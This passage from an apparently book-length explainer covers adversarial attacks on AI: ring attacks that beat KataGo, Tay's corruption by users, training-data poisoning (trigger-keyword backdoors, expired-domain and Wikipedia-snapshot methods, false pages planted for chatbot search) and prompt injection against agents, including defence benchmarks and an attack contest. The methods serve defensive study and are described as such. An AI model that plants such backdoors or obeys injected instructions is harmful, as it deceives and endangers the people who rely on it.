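So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice, and the novice beats the attacker. Game theorists call this non-transitivity, and rock, paper, scissors is the familiar example. Ordinary ratings can't represent it. In the Elo system each player has a single number $R$, and the chance that A beats B is

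$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}} .$$

A novice beat the attacker twice, even though its 97.3% win rate would put it about 620 points above KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, in effect estimates KataGo's rating at 4,096 visits as about 5,120, on a scale where no human has passed 3,877. The attacker would therefore rate about 5,750.

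A rating summarises how a player does against its usual opponents, so it is an average. The matching measure of worst-case performance is exploitability, which compares the best possible opponent with perfect play:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v^* .$$

Here $u(\pi', \pi)$ is the win rate of strategy $\pi'$ against $\pi$, and $v^*$ is the win rate that perfect play guarantees, which is 0.5 if the players take each colour equally often. Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, which has around $10^{172}$ positions. But any opponent's win rate minus $v^*$ is a lower bound on exploitability, so KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5.

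KataGo is a strong counterexample to the expectation that self-play makes a Go program hard to exploit. An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that nobody can exploit. Real self-play can fail to converge in a game like rock, paper, scissors, but earlier researchers had argued that games such as Go become more transitive as the players get stronger. In self-play, KataGo meets only opponents that play as it does, and none of them gives away most of the board for a hundred moves to build a trap.

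### Fourteen games out of fifteen

Pelrine studied records of the attacker's games, then played without computer help. *Human games*, a page on the researchers' website, lists his results. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that someone outside the team ran on KGS, where it was the strongest bot available.

Wang and colleagues' paper gives Pelrine's win rate against this bot as greater than 90%. News reports said he won 14 games out of 15, a figure RobertJasiek repeated on a Go forum in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*. Both figures describe the same series, since 14 out of 15 is 93.3%. In the game he lost, Pelrine captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Fifteen games is a small sample, so his true win rate could have been as low as 68%. Even 68% would be extraordinary against a program that professionals can hardly ever beat.

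His method was broadly the same as the attacker's. He built a small group, let the bot surround it and form a ring, surrounded the ring, and tried to make the ring's capture certain before the bot defended. He also had to hold enough of the remaining board for the capture to decide the game.

Pelrine then gave the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, and won each time. A professional who received nine stones would beat any opponent practically every time. In 2026 the professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. By move 141 of the nine-stone game, Pelrine had surrounded the ring, but his encirclement had many gaps, and the bot could easily have made its group safe or captured key stones. It did neither, and resigned after losing the group.

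The same idea worked on other programs. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero, an independent open-source program, when each had 100,000 visits a move. At 4,096 visits he won six of nine games against Leela Zero. Other people have since used ring attacks against several more programs, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

### Whether the credit belongs to the machine

One objection to the headline is that a machine found the weakness and the amateur only carried out its plan. In *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion from 2023, one participant called the framing misleading because the strategy came from a program that had used an estimated 7% to 14% of KataGo's training computation. Another replied that anybody preparing to play the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would study his games with a computer and happily use any refutation it found. The first participant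 doubted that a player could claim the win after querying a simulation of Carlsen millions of times.

The objection is right about the discovery. David Wu, who created KataGo, wrote in the forum thread that he had tested several programs on ring positions in 2020 or 2021, and that all of them misjudged the positions in the same way. So experts knew of the blind spot, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used it to win before their attacker did. Winning that way also requires knowing how to steer the program into such a position.

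Carrying out the plan took more than copying moves. The attacker program won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves, so it kept getting the other programs' replies wrong. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero, which suggests that he understood the idea well enough to adapt it. The comparison is rough, because Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits against the program and 4,096 against Pelrine.

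Like Pelrine, Pearce and Landers had help from a computer, which found the words that Proofpoint's filter scored well before they wrote the emails themselves. Who deserves the credit hardly matters to anyone defending a program, because a method that a person can remember needs no access to the target and spreads easily. According to the forum thread, a 5 kyu player, far weaker than Pelrine, had reported beating a bot this way about two months before Pelrine's result became news.

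### Why a ring

Wu's suggested explanation is that KataGo's network had learned to count a group's liberties by passing a running count from stone to stone. The networks at that time were convolutional, so each layer combined information only from neighbouring points. Information about one end of a group could reach the other end only by moving along the stones, one step per layer.

Here is a simplified version. Number the stones of a group from left to right, and let $\ell_k$ be the number of liberties next to stone $k$. One count travels right and another travels left:

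$$E_k = \ell_k + E_{k-1}, \qquad W_k = \ell_k + W_{k+1} .$$

The total at stone $k$ is $E_{k-1} + \ell_k + W_{k+1}$. If the stones form a line, each count starts at an end and the total is correct. A ring has no ends, so the counts keep going round and add the same liberties again. In a ring of 20 stones with three liberties, each count has gone round twice after 40 steps and reached 6, so the total is about 12. A group with twelve liberties is usually in no immediate danger, but one with three may be about to be captured.

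The method also works for groups that branch, as long as no branch leads back to the start. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are extremely common and a few layers can take in the whole shape. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. Training therefore put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method that handles large rings.

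The best evidence for this is that the error disappears when somebody edits a position to break the ring, even if the group inside remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. A few channels in one of the later layers changed sharply when the edit broke the ring. Wu was over 70% confident in the broad explanation, but told the forum that it was "definitely" not proven.

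### Training on the attack

Wu had already begun to repair KataGo. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions with rings that he had selected and edited by hand. The share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. This is a form of adversarial training, and at first it worked very well. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with a moderate amount of search.

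Wu had warned that the network was learning mostly about positions close to the final capture, and that a trap set further in advance would probably still succeed. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the repaired network. The attacker then won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. The extra training also made it weaker against the old KataGo, where its win rate fell from 97.3% to about 56%.

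Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences and trained new attackers against each. The first was Wu's repair, after a further year of training. The second alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which lets each layer combine information from anywhere on the board. The table gives the attacker's training computation as a share of the target's, including the computation used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

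| Target | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
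| After nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack, which does not involve rings, exploits Go's ban on moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo gives up two stones, which is normally harmless because it can take one back at once. The attacker arranges the game so that the rule blocks this recapture and brings one of the attacker's dead groups back to life. Wu found that the network's outputs for these positions did not change when he changed the version of the rule. The trap is only two or three moves deep, so more search exposes it, and the attack quickly becomes less effective above about 1,000 visits.

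Wu added examples of these attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. A new attacker still beat the May 2024 network with a longer and larger ring.

### Nine rounds

In each round of the second defence, the target played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the attacker again on the improved target. After each round the target won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it had just trained on, and it coped well with earlier attackers. But the retrained attackers kept finding new versions of the ring, larger or smaller, nearer the edge or the centre, with a different group inside. To a human these are minor variations, and anyone who can defend against one can defend against nearly all.

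This defence helped somewhat. Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers separately from the series, which won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Only the last attacker in the series won often against deep search, and it built on all the earlier rounds. The separate attackers might have improved with longer training, since the original attacker made little progress for a few hundred days of computing on one graphics processor and then quickly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

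The defence also weakened KataGo's play. The undefended KataGo beat the final target in 66% of games at 4,096 visits. Over the whole series, finding new attacks took about 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited how many attacks the target could learn from.

### Changing the network

Wu's account of stone-by-stone counting suggests that a transformer might avoid the error, though Wu had said he had no idea whether it would. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer entirely by self-play. With deep search it played at about the level of a top professional, and it won two of three games against professionals.

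The original attacker, which had never met a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. In total, training the attacker took 4.7 times as much computation as training the transformer, largely because the transformer had trained only briefly. The attacker's additional training alone took less computation than the transformer's training. The experiment tested whether convolution causes the weakness, and it showed that a network can have the weakness without convolution. The transformer also became more vulnerable to rings as it became stronger in ordinary play.

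The researchers therefore think self-play is the more likely cause. A program that plays only opponents that match its strength and choose moves the same way is unlikely to explore unusual positions. It can learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly on rings.

In 2024 Wu took a similar view but put more weight on how little the network generalises. Fights between large groups vary enormously, and self-play covers the ordinary ones fairly well. The network can't apply what it learns from these well enough to rings, which are too rare in self-play for it to learn separately. Each new attacker probably finds one or two of the many remaining gaps and stops searching. The nine rounds fit this account, because training on one ring helped so little with the next.

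Pelrine also tried the newer attacks by hand. He beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits after more than twenty attempts with one kind of ring, then at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the larger kind. He found the transformer the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits. He succeeded with the gift attack only when KataGo had a single visit, and failed at 256 and 512.

Defending against any one fixed attack was easy in all these experiments, but every defence failed, at least in part, against an attacker who could train again, as defences for language models also tend to. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding faster ways to generate varied attacks, so that a program can train on many more of them. They also suggest training against a population of different opponents, or letting the program keep learning while an attacker probes it. Wang and colleagues had already noted that beating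 a repaired network took more computation than beating an undefended one, and thought that enough adversarial training might eventually make attacks require too much computation.

### Networks since May 2024

The published tests appear to stop with the May 2024 network. KataGo's training has continued, and in 2026 the project released a new design based on transformers. AI Sensei, an online service that analyses Go games with KataGo, reports stronger analysis at essentially the same speed and "fewer misreads in complicated fights" in its post *Transformers are here*. The post gives no result for ring attacks.

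The attacker from 2022 would probably fail against these networks, since Wu's repair had already stopped it in 2023. It is much less clear how the networks would do against a newly trained attacker. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues built was small and trained only briefly, so its weakness doesn't settle the question. They also cite a hybrid of the transformer and convolutional designs that resisted ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but still misjudged some of them. Whenever researchers have trained a new attacker against a strong network, the attacker has won, at least at some level of search. The current networks would therefore probably lose too, though the attack might take many more resources than it did in 2022.

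## The chatbot corrupted by its users, and poisoned training data

KataGo learned only from games that its developers had set up, but Microsoft told the public that its chatbot Tay would learn from anybody who talked to it. Within a day of going on Twitter in March 2016, Tay was posting racist abuse, and Microsoft took it down.

Microsoft made Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, for research on conversation. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Tay went live on Wednesday 23 March. By Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, had apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one, and that Tay would return only when the company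 could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and it posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

### Repeating and learning

One trick worked without Tay learning anything. Users wrote "repeat after me" and a message, and Tay posted the message (The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2016). A student newspaper is a weak source, but a Microsoft spokesperson gave a similar account in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, blaming a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Lee did not identify the flaw in his apology.

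eWeek wrote that Tay first parroted users and later generated offensive posts of its own. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces, names users of the message board 4chan as the attackers and treats the case as poisoning, on the grounds that conversations with Tay directly influenced the chatbot.

The public record doesn't show whether Tay learned abuse from its users or only repeated their messages. If it only repeated them, the worst posts should have gone to people who asked for them, and Microsoft could have fixed the problem by removing one feature. If it learned, people who had never heard of the campaign should have received abuse too, and Microsoft would have needed to restore an earlier version. Tay could also have stored users' phrases and reused them without any change to its weights, and some of the offensive posts could have come from the data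 Microsoft built it on. Users certainly got Tay to repeat things and may well have taught it some abuse, but nobody outside Microsoft can say how much. Tay is therefore a weak example of poisoning, even though MITRE classifies it as one.

### How planted data changes a model

Poisoning works through ordinary training. The attacker gets some examples into the data, and the developer then chooses the weights $\theta$ that make the total error small:

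$$L(\theta) = \sum_{\text{clean}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \sum_{\text{planted}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big).$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the model's answer to $x$ is from the answer $y$ in the data. Nothing in the sum distinguishes the planted examples from the clean ones, so training fits them too. The result depends on whether the clean examples push the model toward different answers.

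Suppose the naive Bayes spam filter from earlier was trained on 10,000 spam messages and 10,000 genuine ones. The word "invoice" appears in 100 of the spam messages and 900 of the genuine ones, so its weight is $\log(0.01/0.09)$, or about −2.2, which makes a message look more genuine. An attacker who wants to make the filter useless to accountants can send spam full of invoices and wait for users to report it. After the filter learns from about 880 of these messages, the word's weight reaches zero. Clean data dilutes this kind of general damage, so if the filter had learned from ten times as much mail, the attacker would need about 8,800.

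Now suppose the attacker invents a word that nobody else uses and sends 20 harmless newsletters containing it, which users accept as genuine. Filters of this kind usually add one to every count to avoid dividing by zero, so the word's weight is roughly $\log(1/21)$, or −3.0. The weight is the same whether the filter learned from 20,000 messages or 200,000, because nobody else's messages contain the word. The attacker can later put the word in spam as a trigger, which a test on ordinary mail would not reveal.

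Someone may have tried to make antivirus firms' detectors worse overall by poisoning their training data. According to MITRE's record on PromptRiskDB, McAfee's researchers noticed in 2020 that a virus-sharing service had received a burst of samples from one ransomware family. A tool had rewritten one original file into many variants. Some of them would not run, but detectors still classified them as that ransomware. A vendor that used the service's samples would train its detector partly on broken files labeled as ransomware.

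### Learning after release

Most poisoners must get their data into a training set and then wait months for a model trained on it. When a model learns from its users, anyone with an account can contribute data and see within hours whether it worked. A coordinated group can also supply a large share of a small training set. If a new chatbot trains each night on that day's 100,000 messages, 200 people who send 250 messages each have written half of that night's training data.

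Learning after release can also help the defender. Once the attacker puts the invented word into spam and users report 20 of those messages, the filter's next update brings the word's weight back to about zero. Monthly retraining similarly helped Android malware detectors in tests by Herzog and colleagues. The benefit depends on who supplies the labels and how long the developer waits before training on them. Reports from established users, held for a few days, would help the filter without giving a crowd of new accounts the same influence over it.

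### About 250 documents

Developers first train large language models on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control some percentage of that text to poison a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch.

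The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, the usual ratio, so the largest got more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed keyword and then several hundred random tokens. The attack counted as successful if a model wrote gibberish after the keyword and behaved normally otherwise.

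The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is higher the harder a text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to guess as a pick from 50 equally likely options. An attack counted as successful if the keyword raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every size of model by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

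The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of more data from the effect of a bigger model. The keyword still started to work after a model had trained on roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The last column below shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the data, the share an earlier study assumed.

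| Weights in the model | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If attackers had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger training sets would protect developers, since attackers would need about six million documents for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens. But if attackers need only a fixed number of documents, larger training sets make developers more vulnerable, because developers collect from more sources while the attacker's task stays the same size, and one person can write 250 web pages.

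The invented word in the spam filter suggests why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share of the training data. Ordinary text almost never contains the keyword, so adding more of it teaches a model little about what should follow the keyword. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution of the poisoned ones.

Fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on a smaller set of examples, gave a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples and planted a trigger that made it answer in German. At all three sizes the trigger came to work more than 80% of the time somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a curve to the success rate for $\beta$ poisoned examples among $n$:

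$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}} .$$

On this curve, a hundred times as much data requires only about five more poisoned examples. The curve reaches 80% at 32 to 37 examples, earlier than the real runs did, perhaps because its constants are rounded. It therefore supports the slow growth more strongly than it supports any particular number.

### Limits of the result

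Making a model output gibberish after a keyword is about the least harmful backdoor an attacker could plant, and probably one of the easiest. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The fine-tuning experiments included a trigger that made models comply with harmful requests, and there too the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. But that attack required access to the fine-tuning data, which is much harder to reach than the web.

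The trigger also has to survive the rest of training. When Souly and colleagues kept training a poisoned model on clean text, a language-switching trigger slowly weakened. They also simulated safety training by teaching models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the trigger's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo and to almost zero in a smaller open model. This test favoured the defender, who already knew what the planted behaviour was. They also cite an earlier Anthropic experiment in which triggers planted during fine-tuning survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Souly and colleagues don't claim to have demonstrated an attack that works from start to finish.

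Anthropic argues that publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker's main difficulty was always getting a page into the training data, and one who could guarantee a place for a single page could make that page longer. The attacker must also commit first, and the developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Gilmer and colleagues described this order, which favours the defender, but it helps only developers who carry out those inspections.

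### Getting into the data

Attackers can cheaply place data in at least some training collections. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied sets of captioned images that their makers distribute as lists of web addresses. Anyone who wants the images must download them from those addresses, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one can serve any picture under the old caption.

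At 2023 prices, \$60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. In a local test, altering 1,000 images was enough to make a model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. The researchers bought some expired domains to see who would request images from them. They served no images, but in six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

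An attacker could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Wikipedia's operators made these snapshots twice a month, copying articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out when an article would be copied and edit it just beforehand. The edit would stay in the snapshot after volunteers had removed it from the live page.

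In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already bought domains for this purpose and found none, but they examined only two image sets.

### Pages that a chatbot looks up

Many chatbots now search the web when they lack an answer, so a false page can change what they tell people even if they were never trained on it. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

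*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) treats this as training-data poisoning, but the speed of the effect suggests that it worked through search. Germain distinguished the two in his BBC article, excerpted on SoylentNews, and said he had targeted search. MITRE also lists them as separate techniques, *Poison Training Data* and *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, the second of which covers false content placed where an AI tool will retrieve it.

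| | Material a model trains on | Material a model looks up |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before it has an effect | Until the next training run, often months | Hours or days |
| How long it lasts | As long as the model is in use, unless later training removes it | As long as the search finds the page |
| What the user can see | Usually nothing | Often a link to the source |
| Remedy | More training, or an earlier version | Drop the page from the results |

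A web page can affect a model both when the model retrieves it and through training. Developers may later collect a false page for training, and Anthropic notes that somebody could put a poisoned model's trigger keyword on a website to make the model useless whenever it reads that site. Retrieved pages can also contain hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection, which is a harder problem.

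*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how often false pages turn up in chatbots' answers. A data void is a search term with little or no reliable material on the web. The researchers devised 56 of them, published one page on each, and questioned free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Their pages turned up in 31% of 504 answers.

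Where the researchers hosted the page mattered most. Pages on a six-year-old website appeared in 78% of Gemini's answers and 38% of ChatGPT's, while pages on new sites that the researchers never submitted to Google appeared in none. Adding statistics, citations and a summary, as marketers advise, made no detectable difference. Sceptical questions barely reduced the success rate. Among answers that used the planted page, 41% carried a warning when the question was sceptical, compared with 16% when it was neutral and about 27% across all questions.

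These were easy targets, since nobody else had written about the topics. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports another experiment in which four search tools cited an invented concept within a week, but attempts with most other topics failed. Commercial subjects are also vulnerable. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) reports that a researcher got ChatGPT to recommend an invented deodorant brand over real ones. Germain found companies doing similar things with health products and financial advice.

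*Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google has since updated its spam policy to include attempts to manipulate AI answers. The company says this only clarifies rules it already enforced.

Trusting a claim only if several pages make it helps only when the pages have different owners and the system can tell a page that supports the claim from one that debunks it. After Germain's article came out, a Business Insider reporter published a rival page that ranked her first, but the chatbot she tried still named him. Germain thinks this was probably because more pages mentioned his title, including his own BBC article, which said the title was false.

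### Provenance, filtering and rollback

Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from, who supplied it and when. The simplest way to check it is with a file's hash, or fingerprint. If the maker of an image set publishes a hash for each picture, later users can reject any picture that has changed, including those swapped in by an attacker who bought an expired domain. Six of the ten data sets that Carlini and colleagues studied adopted such checks, but three newer ones came out without them.

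Strict hash checks can discard much of a dataset. By April 2022, some 175 million of LAION-400M's pictures no longer matched the originals, and a sample of the altered sites showed no sign of malice. A user who insisted on exact matches would have thrown away over 40% of the set, possibly without excluding any attackers. A hash also confirms only that the data haven't changed since somebody first collected them, so it can't detect a page that was false from the start.

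Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia snapshot its articles in random order, or hold edits back for a while and apply any corrections before the snapshot. A delay would also suit a chatbot that learns from its users. It would give moderators time to notice a campaign, but the model would adapt more slowly.

Filtering would probably catch the documents in the 250-document study, because random tokens look nothing like normal text, but an attacker who wants a subtler effect could write fluent pages that are harder to filter. Even an imperfect filter makes the attack harder. If it removes 99% of poisoned pages, the attacker has to place about 25,000 to get 250 through, and 25,000 similar pages are easier to spot. Testing the finished model is less promising. Souly and colleagues ran one of their poisoned models on seven standard tests, and its scores were within one percentage point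 of the clean model's.

Version control lets a developer return to an earlier model, which is more useful when retraining is quick. The maker of a spam filter can restore yesterday's version in minutes. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, however, the keyword began to work between about 45% and 75% of the way through training, so going back to a point before then would mean repeating between a quarter and just over half of the run. The developer would first have to find and remove the poisoned documents, and provenance helps most with this step. A developer who finds one bad page and knows its source can look for others from the same place, but without a record of sources has to search the whole collection.

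## The contests in which people broke language model defences

Germain's hot dog page changed what chatbots told people, but a web page can also change what a chatbot does. This matters most for agents, which are language models that can call other software to send email, run code or make bookings. Researchers have offered cash prizes to people who can hijack agents despite their defences. In one contest, reported in October 2025, the contestants beat every challenge.

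### Hidden text in a CV

Suppose a firm uses a language model to screen job applications. Its software gives the model one text, made up of the firm's instruction to score the CV against the job's requirements, followed by the CV. A candidate adds a line to the CV, perhaps in white letters on a white page, telling the system to approve it for interview. A human recruiter would see nothing odd, but the model receives the hidden line and may follow it. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the candidate never had access to the firm's system, whereas in a direct one the attacker types into the chat.

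The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, which published it in December 2025. He wanted to correct the comparison that many security specialists make between the two attacks. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a careless website pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, a visitor can type a piece of SQL and make the database run it.

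SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, and programmers know how to stop it with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database engine cannot interpret that text as an instruction.

A language model has no separate place for the CV. It receives a sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, computes

$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n),$$

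adds a next token and repeats the process. The firm's instruction and the candidate's CV are stretches of the same sequence. Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to ignore instructions inside them, but this only makes obedience less likely. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can fix SQL injection.

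This argument shows that language models offer no guarantee. It doesn't show how often an attack works, which researchers have to measure.

### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its maker's restrictions. Most of the defences' designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had typically tested against a fixed list of old attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

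Three of the defences add wording to the prompt, for example by marking some of the text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. Three others train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, separate classifiers that look for suspicious text. The last two rely on a secret. Data Sentinel, for example, asks a model to repeat a hidden word while reading the suspect text, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails.

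The automated attacks all worked in a loop. A program proposed some text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the best attempts to write new ones. In the search attack, a language model wrote the new attempts, up to 800 per scenario. Another version also used reinforcement learning to adjust the attacking model's weights. Attacks that compute gradients, which work well on images, were unreliable on text because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount.

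The researchers tested most of the prompt injection defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent handles things like email, travel and workplace chat. The table shows the results when the agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo, and the last column shows how many of the users' own tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Type | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median tries to first success | Users' tasks completed |
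|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt wording | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

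PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely, so they would have looked perfect in a test with that attack alone. PIGuard held up best against the search, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with PIGuard in place. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would stay as robust if tuned to raise fewer false alarms. Monotonic malware detectors have a similar trade-off.

The other five defences did no better. The search raised attackers' success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, from the reported 2% to 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers, which are also trained defences, and against Data Sentinel. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds optimised wording to the prompt to stop jailbreaks.

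The attack did less well when the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, a more resistant model. The fixed attack never worked on it, even without a defence. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. The researchers believed that a larger budget would have brought high success rates here too, but they did not test this. Unlike many real attackers, the search had access to each filter's confidence score, much as Pearce and Landers had access to Proofpoint's.

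### Forty challenges and \$20,000

The same study included a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and \$20,000 in prizes. Each challenge gave contestants a user's task, a harmful task and a box for writing text that the agent would come across while working. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use, then revise the text and try again. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

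A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens the contestant used, and the shortest attack on each challenge won \$200. These rules gave people a reason to keep looking for better attacks after somebody had succeeded. The overall winner received \$8,000.

The contestants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. They may not have beaten every model. In one scenario, the published success rate against two settings of GPT-5 was 0.0%, with or without a filter. That rate may have been rounded down from a few successes among thousands of submissions, or a challenge may have counted as beaten when any of its models failed.

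The organisers tested five defences on six models, using one scenario per defence and running it with and without the defence. Across the 30 comparisons, attackers succeeded more often with the defence in place in 17 and less often in 10. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, the success rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. The defences probably didn't cause these increases. Contestants may have practised on the undefended version first, or the better ones may have spent more time on the defended version. MELON was the exception, lowering the success rate on five of the six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%.

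The search attack was run on 29 of the scenarios that contestants attacked. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% after 800 tries. As a group, the people also needed fewer tries. But this compares up to several hundred people, each with their own ideas, with a single run of a program. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search.

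The human attackers' advantage came largely from their numbers. If ten people each have an independent 30% chance of beating a defence, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or 97%. A company that deploys an agent for the public also faces many potential attackers.

### The same model before and after training

An open contest is a poor way to measure whether a defence has improved, because contestants choose where to spend their effort. For the OpenAI study *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) instead paid 127 people to attack one model before and after training.

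The training taught GPT-5 Mini to give the system's instructions top priority, followed by the application developer's, the user's, and last anything that arrives through a tool. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. During training, an attacking model wrote new conflicting instructions to test the current version of GPT-5 Mini, and a short program checked whether each answer had kept the higher-ranked rule. The rules were simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying only in a certain format.

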